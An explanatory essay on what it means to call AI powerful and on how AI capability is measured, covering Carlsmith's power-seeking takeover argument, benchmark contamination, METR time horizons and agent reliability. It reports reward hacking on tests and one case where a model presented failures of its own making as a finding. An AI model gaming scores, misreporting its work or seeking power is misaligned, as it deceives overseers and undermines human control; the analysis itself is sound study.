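# How powerful is AI? Whether its capability is overestimated, and how to define and measure power in arguments about AI risk

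## What people mean when they call AI powerful

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a family of techniques that let computers draw inferences from data, write text, make images, plan toward goals and learn from experience. Some researchers, and the heads of some companies that build AI, think it could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Their arguments usually include the claim that AI is, or will become, powerful. A common reply is that people overestimate AI. Both claims can be hard to interpret because "powerful" has several meanings, and good evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

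The research group AI Impacts has collected ten arguments that AI poses an existential risk, and the meaning of "power" varies among them. In one, highly competent AI systems gain the power to achieve their own goals. In another, people gain power through AI and use that power to choose a future that most others would find catastrophic. A third concerns "powerful black boxes", systems whose inner workings their developers do not understand. Here "powerful" means little more than "able to do damage on a large scale".

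### One legal adviser, four questions

A model could write excellent legal advice but be able to do nothing except reply to the problems people type in. It would have no email account, no money and no access to a court's filing system.

Capability is what an AI system can do on a stated kind of task, given suitable instructions, tools and time. AI's capability at drafting advice is high.

A model that only gives legal advice has little power-to, meaning the ability to bring about a range of outcomes. It cannot lodge an appeal, settle a claim or hire a barrister, and it can affect the world only through a person who reads its advice and decides to act on it. If the same model had an email account, a client's credit card and a login for the court's website, its power-to would be far greater, but its score on a test of legal drafting would not change.

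Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do, and it is less obvious whether AI has it. Suppose a tenant is about to move out after a threatening letter from the landlord, but reads an AI model's advice and stays. The model has changed what the tenant does through advice alone. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) counts influencing a person's beliefs and desires as one way of exercising power over them, along with changing their options and directly helping or harming them. Lazar regards chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases of systems with power over their users. Even tiny effects on each user may add up. Lazar points out that in an evenly split electorate, moving every voter by a fraction of a per cent could have a very large effect.

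But the power may belong to the model's controller, meaning a person or body able to decide what an AI system does, such as its developer, its operator or a government. Suppose the company that runs the legal model has instructed it to steer tenants toward settling. Lazar's rough test is that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under the effective control of some other agent. The model fails the last condition, so the company has the power and the model is its tool. If a system acts on what it has learned, at a speed and scale that its operators cannot effectively control, Lazar thinks that perhaps the system itself exercises power. It would not have to be conscious to do so.

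The remaining sense is the power AI gives to the people who control it, which depends on who else has the same AI. A chain of landlords with sole use of the legal model could contest every dispute at almost no cost, against tenants who can't afford a lawyer. If the tenants also had the model, the landlords would lose much of that advantage. Lazar expects AI in general to empower those with access to it, who are mostly already advantaged, but thinks language models might help people who can't currently afford professional expertise.

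A system with little capability can also give its users power over people. A housing office, for example, might allot flats with a points formula in a spreadsheet. The formula has almost no capability, and nobody would call it powerful AI, yet the office uses it to decide who gets a home. Lazar thinks many of the same ethical and political issues arise whether such a decision relies on a deep neural network or a simple statistical formula.

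### Power in political theory

Power-to and power-over come from a much older literature. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that a person who has dealings with others can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. Intelligence is therefore one possible basis of power among many, along with strength, money and office, and the definition leaves open how much it matters.

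Resistance matters in Weber's account. The tenant gladly took the model's advice, so we can learn little from that example about whether the model would prevail over a tenant who resisted. Weber's definition also requires an actor with a will. It is natural to say that a company has one, but whether a language model does is disputed.

Weber distinguished power from the narrower concept of *Herrschaft* ("imperative control" in the translation), which is the probability that a given group of people will obey a given command. A big bank that can force other banks into a cartel has power over them, but it has *Herrschaft* only if it can issue orders and expect the others to obey them as orders. An AI company whose customers could not do without its product would seem to be in the same position as the big bank.

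Other theorists define power as an ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), the classic statement of this view is Thomas Hobbes's definition of a person's power as their present means of obtaining some future apparent good. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin pointed to the word's kinship with the French *pouvoir*, to be able, and Steven Lukes added that such an ability may exist without anyone ever using it. Theorists have long disagreed about how the two notions are related. Lukes came to treat power-over as a special case of power-to, namely the capacity to impose one's will on others, while Pitkin held that they are different concepts and should not be merged. On either view, a system can have a great deal of one and hardly any of the other. A program that designs and runs chemistry experiments in an empty laboratory can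 bring about many outcomes but has no one to impose its will on.

### Carlsmith's "power" and Amodei's "powerful AI"

Much of the recent debate goes back to Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. A footnote defines power as whatever tends to be useful, in a particular environment, to many kinds of agents with many different aims. Money is the obvious example, because it helps with almost any goal. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), by the philosopher Adam Bales, adopts this definition and adds control of general-purpose technologies, such as those for computing and generating energy. Carlsmith also suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has, because an agent with more options is more likely to have a good one. Other researchers have expressed this idea mathematically.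 These accounts are closest to power-to, although some things that fit Carlsmith's definition, such as social influence, work through other people.

In the abstract of the same report, however, Carlsmith writes of building "relevantly powerful" AI systems, where "powerful" means sufficiently capable. In the full text, Carlsmith defines a system as having "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks which, at a high level of performance, "grant significant power in today's world". The tasks Carlsmith has in mind are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The definition therefore identifies a capability by the power it is supposed to bring. Carlsmith concedes that the standard is imprecise, and that the skills that bring power can change considerably as society and technology change.

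Some people who worry about AI's skill also think it could gain power in other ways. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, use "supercapability" to mean great ability at tasks that are useful for gaining power, then describe two other routes to power. Software is easy to copy, so a great many AI systems could act together. People might also simply hand power over, as a military would if it gave AI control of its drones.

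Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, means something else again. In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeated a definition of "powerful AI" from the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Such a system would have these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and mathematics.
- It can use every interface open to a person who works remotely, including text, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
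- It can go off and work on a task for hours, days or weeks, and ask for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computing resources that trained it can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world may slow them down.
- The copies can work separately or together.

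Amodei sums up powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Our legal adviser would not meet his full definition, however good its advice, because it lacks the interfaces the definition requires.

Only the item about Nobel Prize winners concerns what Amodei calls "pure intelligence". Working alone for weeks is also a capability, but access to the internet and laboratory equipment is power-to, and the number of copies is quantity. The definition doesn't cover whether anyone obeys the system or who gives it instructions. Amodei treats those as separate worries, and an AI that meets his definition could raise either one. The "country" might have hostile goals of its own, in which case the AI would hold the power. Or a dictator or company that built it might use it to dominate everyone else, in which case the controller would hold the power.

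### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument uses two more terms. Misaligned behaviour is behaviour that a system's designers did not intend and that results from a problem with its objectives rather than a lack of competence. For example, a trading program is misaligned if it competently pursues an end its designers never wanted, but not if it just misjudges a share price. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, including power. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system whose only goal is to prove theorems. It could still use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers.

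Carlsmith's premises are about what will happen by 2070, and each one assumes that those before it are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced capability, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what gaining power over people would do for those plans.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build them so that they would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
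4. Some of the deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and with a large impact, say more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. This power-seeking grows to the point where practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith attaches a probability to each premise, but the premises also differ in whether they concern capability or power. Premises 1 and 2 concern capability, covering what the systems can do and why anyone would want systems that do it. Premise 3 introduces power, but only as an objective a system might pursue, and a system can seek power without having any. By premise 4 the systems must have some power, since they can't do a trillion dollars' worth of damage without the means to do it.

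Premise 5 makes the strongest claim about power. Carlsmith warns that the move from seeking power to getting and keeping it is "non-trivial", and that success depends on the opposition a system faces as well as on its own ability. He thinks people could lose power to many competing AI systems without any one system dominating, just as chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans even though no one human rules the world. But the premise requires that people lose power, and Bales observes that this claim needs a separate defence even if AI systems gain a great deal of power. The claim also depends on what counts as a loss. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, defines a person's disempowerment by outcomes and not by any decline in the person's capacities.

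Premise 6 is a judgement about how bad the loss would be. None of the six premises covers the power that AI gives to the people who control it, because Carlsmith deliberately leaves out catastrophes in which AI empowers the wrong people.

### Overestimated by whom, and for when?

The question "Is AI overestimated?" leaves out whose estimate might be too high, what quantity it is for, and at what date. The answer changes with each of these.

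When people call AI powerful, they can mean different quantities, and the same person may overestimate one and underestimate another. A tenant who trusts every citation in a legal AI model's answers may well overestimate its reliability, which is how consistently it gets things right. But the tenant may never have thought about what a large landlord could do with ten thousand copies of the model, and so may underestimate the power it gives the people who control it.

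People who estimate AI's power also disagree, and often they are estimating different things. Bales reports that Yann LeCun has called the existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous". Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award in computing with LeCun, take the threat seriously. LeCun's remark is about the conclusion of an argument like Carlsmith's. Someone could agree with it and still expect Amodei's country of geniuses to arrive on schedule, if they thought that the AIs would be easy to align or that humans would stay in control.

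Claims about AI's power can refer to different dates. In January 2024, Bales and colleagues wrote that AI systems would probably need much greater power to affect the world before they could cause a catastrophe. That was a judgement about the systems of the time, and it is compatible with almost any view about later ones. Two years later, Amodei thought that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, but allowed that progress might be far slower. Nobody can check a forecast like that until the date arrives, whereas someone can test now whether a model drafts sound legal advice.

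## How AI ability is measured and how the measurements go wrong

To test whether a model drafts sound legal advice, an evaluator would collect some tenancy problems, write instructions, decide whether the model may look up the law, run it once or several times on each problem, and mark the answers. They might also give the problems to a few solicitors for comparison. The result would be a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a score for the model, say 85%. Each decision about how to test the model can raise or lower its score, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

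### Which tasks go in

If every model fails all of a benchmark's tasks, or solves them all, the models get the same score however much they differ in ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how to avoid this problem by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale. The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

Epoch AI also runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. When its hardest tier, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it, and scores were too low to separate models. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier AI. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the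 maximum to tell strong models apart. The 5% score was a fair description of the models of mid-2025, but anyone who took it to mean that AI was a long way from solving such problems badly underestimated later models.

The choice of tasks can also make a model look more capable than it is. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for a company to train on. Companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where a computer can check the answer, so models get the most practice at the kind of task that is easiest to test. For example, it is much easier to mark an answer about the notice period for a weekly tenancy than to mark whether the model detected that the tenant had left something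 out.

Sometimes a model has already seen the test in its training data, which researchers call contamination. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a project's code and a description of a fault, and has to write a fix. The original fixes are public, so they can easily end up in training data. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes having GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification code.

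### What the model has to work with

A language model on its own can only produce text. To test it on longer work, evaluators put it in a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it. Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the evaluation group METR does this. Its staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the main test and check afterwards whether any limit on the run kept the model from finishing its work. The process takes at least a week or two.

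Evaluators who skip this will get scores that are too low. The effect also makes scores harder to compare over time. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch significantly upgraded its scaffold for that benchmark in February 2026, so a higher score after that date may be partly due to the tools. Some failures are more trivial, such as when an agent gets stuck on a CAPTCHA or a safety filter blocks a harmless request. *Open-World Evaluations* recommends letting a person step in at such points when the aim is to find the upper limit of what a model can do. That is sensible for early warning, but the result then reflects what the model can do with human help.

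Evaluators often do a poor job of eliciting what a model can do, so a failure may reflect a bad setup rather than a lack of ability. A success is stronger evidence, because a model that solves a problem it hasn't seen before can solve problems of that kind at least sometimes.

### One attempt or many

If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.2)^*k*, which is 89% for ten attempts. A hacker who needs only one attack to work may care about the 89%, but the 20% should matter to a solicitor who can file only one document.

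Published scores mix single-attempt and multiple-attempt results. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) draws on about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure the average success rate of a single attempt. But OpenAI counts a simulated network attack as a success if any of 16 attempts works, and Anthropic allows eight attempts at its test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency.

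Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Capability Frontier: Benchmarks miss 82% of model performance* that single attempts by single models hide much of what existing models could do together. They ran 21 models ten times on each problem in 16 benchmarks, covering programming, reasoning, medicine, factual questions and some longer agent tasks. They then estimated how accurate the models would be if a perfect router sent each problem to the model most likely to solve it. They corrected for luck, because the model with the highest of 21 noisy averages may not be the best one. With the router, average accuracy was 88.8%, compared with 82.4% for the best single model on each benchmark, and the error rate was on average 54% lower.

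The 82% comes from a more generous setup, in which every model gets ten tries at every problem and a judge picks out a correct answer if there is one. Average accuracy reaches 95.2%, about 13 percentage points above the best single model. The 82% is the average percentage cut in errors across the 16 benchmarks, so it does not mean that benchmarks "miss 82%" of performance in any ordinary sense. This average gives more weight to an improvement from 97.4% to 100% on an easy programming test than to one from 40.8% to 74.2% on a hard agent test. If the error rates are averaged first, they fall from 17.6% to 4.8%, a cut of 73%.

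Cost is a bigger problem. The abstract describes the comparison as at matched cost, but the paper's tables put the average cost at $0.17 for the best single model and $9.34 for the ten-try arrangement, about 55 times as much. Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is also free and never wrong, so in effect it has the answer key. That matters a lot for a benchmark like GPQA Diamond, whose science questions each have four options. Someone guessing at random would hit the right option at least once in ten tries about 94% of the time, so the arrangement's 100% score there is not impressive.

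The result is more meaningful for programming, where a good set of tests can partly replace the judge. Models also seem to have different strengths, and a combination seems able to beat the best single model. Fowler and colleagues think cleverer procedures could get the same gains for less money. But their 95.2% is an upper limit that nobody has shown how to reach in practice, and even the 88.8% assumes a router that always picks the right model.

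### Marking the answers

Besides contamination, SWE-bench Verified had a second fault, which was that some of the hidden tests used to score a model's code rejected correct code. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In one case, the tests required a function named *get_annotation*, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail. Other tests checked for fixes that the description had not asked for.

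The flawed problems come to about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If the flaws made all of them impossible, an honest and flawless programmer would score about 84%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, which may have been close to the real ceiling. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning referred to a detail from the software's later release notes, which it must have seen in training. Bad tests lowered scores while memorization raised them, and the two effects couldn't be separated using the total score alone. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination.

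Models can also score points without doing the task, for example by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program. Evaluators call this reward hacking. METR searches for it automatically, and then several people review the suspicious runs and correct the scores.

A test that counts only correct answers gives a model no credit for answering "I don't know", even if the answer key is perfect. *Open-World Evaluations* mentions models that always guess, which raises their scores on multiple-choice medical questions but would make them worse at helping doctors decide. The testing firm Artificial Analysis tries to measure this tendency to guess with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a "hallucination rate" of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 50%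 for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

It would be easy to conclude that 59% of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are false, but the denominator is only the questions that the model did not answer correctly:

rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions it declined to answer)

A model that knows 90 answers out of 100 and guesses on 59% of the rest gives about six wrong answers. One that knows 40 and guesses on 11% of the rest gives between six and seven. A user would see about the same number of falsehoods from each, even though the rates are very different. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, which matters to a tenant who can't check a citation.

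### Comparing the model with people

A benchmark percentage has no natural unit, and METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to supply one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the idea of measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes on half of its attempts. The model itself usually takes much less time.

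METR begins by timing people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks in the version that METR used until mid-2026, all broadly related to software. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt each task, typically four attempts in all, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it could not get valid times this way and used an expert's figure instead. METR then runs each model about six times per task and fits a curve to the results:

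log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success and *t* is the human time. α reflects how good the model is overall, and β how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. When *p* is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). With invented values of α = 5 and β = 0.7, and time in minutes, that is about 141 minutes. For 80% success, the left side is log 4, or about 1.39, and the horizon drops to about 36 minutes.

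*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), about 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 197 days over the whole series.

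The last of those horizons is very uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving too few harder ones to set a clear upper limit on its ability. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models available in late 2026, but that estimate is extrapolated from a different index.

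Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on METR's scale represent equal increases in difficulty. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. They instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data and found that it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Their version also predicted success on held-out data better than METR's. They do not dispute the exponential growth, since the fit does not use release dates.

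The time horizon leaves out most of what makes jobs difficult. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that they involve no other people, that mistakes rarely carry a penalty, and that the human completion times come from a small and biased sample. METR concedes much of this. It compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire who has never seen the project, and reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. A model's results also vary among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third of tasks that take about two hours, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task.

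Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That is fair as a warning against reading "12 hours" as a day and a half of somebody's job. Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, while estimates on METR's scale, extrapolated from a general index of capability, are more than 30 times as long. But these objections mostly concern how much real work an hour on the scale represents. They cast much less doubt on the progress itself, since later models solve tasks from the same collection that GPT-4 could not.

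METR has since tried to widen the test with longer and more open-ended tasks, in a November update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks depend on judgement, so a computer can check less of the work, and reinforcement learning has less feedback to train models with.

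### Was Mythos overhyped?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, saying it was a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Some commentators saw this as a turning point. Others thought that a company in need of investors had published what amounted to advertising, and that people who should have known better had repeated it.

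The critics had a good example in one of Anthropic's tests, where Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into successful attacks 72% of the time, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.6. But the test used an imitation of Firefox without some critical defences, and nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, both since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%. The 72% figure was accurate for that test but a poor guide to how easily the model could attack a browser on someone's laptop. Anthropic's defenders noted that businesses don't usually advertise by calling their product dangerous and publishing their own mistakes. Wiblin, responding in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* to the charge of having been too alarmist, was "50/50" on whether the claims went too far.

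Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and treated the two abilities separately. On exploiting known flaws, Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. According to Epoch, some people had found the two models equally good because they had tested an early version of Mythos or used benchmarks on which both models were already near the maximum.

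The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Among 21 large organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. There is no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code that would settle this. On curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thinks Mythos's advantage in finding flaws probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws are serious.

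Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also found that Mythos improved on earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. The people who called the jump in exploitation hype were therefore wrong. But the journalist Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems, and nobody had shown that it could break into a well-guarded bank.

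### What a score permits one to say

A test has construct validity if it measures what its users take it to measure, and a plausible name is no evidence of that. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined twelve benchmarks, four of them "economic", with results from 421 models and settings. If the economic benchmarks measured a separate ability, their scores should rise and fall together in a way that the other benchmarks do not share, but they did not form a separate group. A single underlying factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks had in common, and newer models tended to score higher on it. Zhu's predictive tests also picked up useful information that a single overall index misses, but a high score on an economic benchmark may still reflect much the same thing as a high score on any other.

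An evaluator might accurately report that this version of the legal model, with access to the statutes and one attempt per problem, gave advice that two solicitors judged sound on 85% of 200 new tenancy problems. If another model got 70% under the same conditions, and the gap is larger than chance would produce, the evaluator can say that the first is better at such problems. They can't say how much better, because the remaining 15% of the problems might be slightly harder than the rest or enormously harder. To say that the model would give sound advice to 85% of actual tenants, they would need reason to think that the 200 problems resemble the ones tenants bring, including the muddled ones. If the model had scored only 20%, the evaluator should try better instructions and tools before reporting that it can't do the work.

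## From test scores to useful work

Suppose a housing charity reads that the legal model gives sound advice on 85% of new tenancy problems, and wants to use it. Someone has to build a service that can take in tenants' letters and documents and pass them to the model. The charity's advisers have to learn when to trust it. If the insurer wants a qualified person to approve every answer, the number of tenants the charity can help will still depend on how many qualified people it employs. A better model would not remove most of these obstacles.

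In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) use this to argue more generally that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. They distinguish between AI methods (such as language models), applications (such as a code editor built on a language model) and adoption, and argue that each moves at its own speed. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

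They give a reason for delay at each stage. A method that works most of the time can be impressive, but it has to work nearly every time to be a useful product, which they call the gap between capability and reliability. People then need time to learn new tools. Organisations change even more slowly, and factories gained little from electric power until their owners rebuilt them around it. Some lessons can only be learned through use, which is one reason self-driving cars took decades. AI also often speeds up work that wasn't causing the delay. For example, if landlords and tenants both get the legal model, each side may just file longer arguments.

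This argument doesn't require AI progress to stall. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that disappointment with GPT-5 was no reason to accept their view, nor would a breakthrough be a reason to reject it. Benchmarks therefore can't settle whether they are right. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, pair each later stage with a better measure: studies of how much a product helps its users, then surveys of use, then economic statistics.

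### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose the charity has an AI agent handle a whole case in 20 steps, from reading the tenancy agreement to filing a form with the court. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the case, the chance of success is *p*²⁰. That is about 82% if each step is 99% reliable, and about 36% if each is 95% reliable.

To finish nine cases in ten, the agent would need to get about 99.5% of steps right, or 99.95% if the case had 200 steps. Small improvements in per-step accuracy can therefore make a useless agent useful quite suddenly, after a period when its scores rose but people got little work out of it.

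Real errors often do less damage than the formula implies. One reason is that they cluster. In 100 cases of 20 steps each, an agent that gets 95% of steps right makes about 100 errors. If these fell at random, they would spoil about 64 cases. But an agent that misreads the tenancy agreement will get several later steps in that case wrong as a result. If the errors came in groups of five, they would spoil at most 20 cases.

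The other is that the agent may notice an error and repair it. If it repairs a share *c* of its errors, the failure rate per step drops from (1 − *p*) to (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). An agent that gets 95% of steps right on the first attempt and repairs four in five of its errors fails on 1% of steps, so its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%.

This probably explains why some of the longest successful jobs are in software, where crashes and failed tests reveal mistakes. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design an operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days, and the result boots on a laptop. If the project took 10,000 steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, and mistakes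 couldn't be repaired, it would succeed about once in 22,000 tries. Anthropic chose the example, so it doesn't show how often such projects fail, but it does show that multiplying the error rates of individual steps doesn't set a firm limit on how long a project AI can complete.

Games can also be easy tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test on *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game in which each run is a long series of linked decisions. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. But at the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won only 17% of runs, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

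An agent can't repair a mistake that can't be undone, such as sending the landlord a letter that admits to a debt the tenant doesn't owe. To repair other mistakes, it needs some idea of when it is wrong.

### Is reliability improving?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure reliability separately from accuracy. It tests 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. The newest models are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the paper uses only the 26 tasks that earlier reviewers had found free of errors.

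Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, made tools fail 20% of the time, and asked the agents how confident they were in their finished work. From the results, they calculated twelve metrics of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, where safety means only that mistakes do limited damage.

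Over 24 months of model releases, agents' accuracy rose much faster than their overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another run. Most coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the request was rephrased. Their average confidence came closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA they got no better at telling which of their answers were wrong, an ability they need to correct their mistakes. On τ-bench, the newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than earlier ones, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

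"Reliability" has an unusual meaning in these results. To keep it separate from ability, Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. An agent that improved from 10% to 90% on every task would score 0.64 both times. The finding that reliability has improved little is therefore compatible with a large fall in the number of failures. It means that users have become only slightly better at predicting which runs will fail.

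How much an agent's unpredictable failures matter depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

Companies have begun to publish how often their models succeed on repeated attempts at the same task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that, on a test about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, the model would get about 91% right on a single attempt. More likely, it always gets some questions right and nearly always gets others wrong, in which case it is more consistent than a reader would infer from the 62.5%.

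### Models with a real job to do

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no help.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier criteria. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A colleague would have to understand the experiment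 to catch that mistake, which would use up much of the time the AI had saved.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models and grading by hand. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and fail to recognise which findings mattered. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests they would review their own work poorly.

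The leading score rose by 17 points in under a month, but the test has too few tasks for the exact figure to mean much. The test also understates what AI already does at Epoch, because removing tasks that models can do makes AI look less capable. Before the October results, Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

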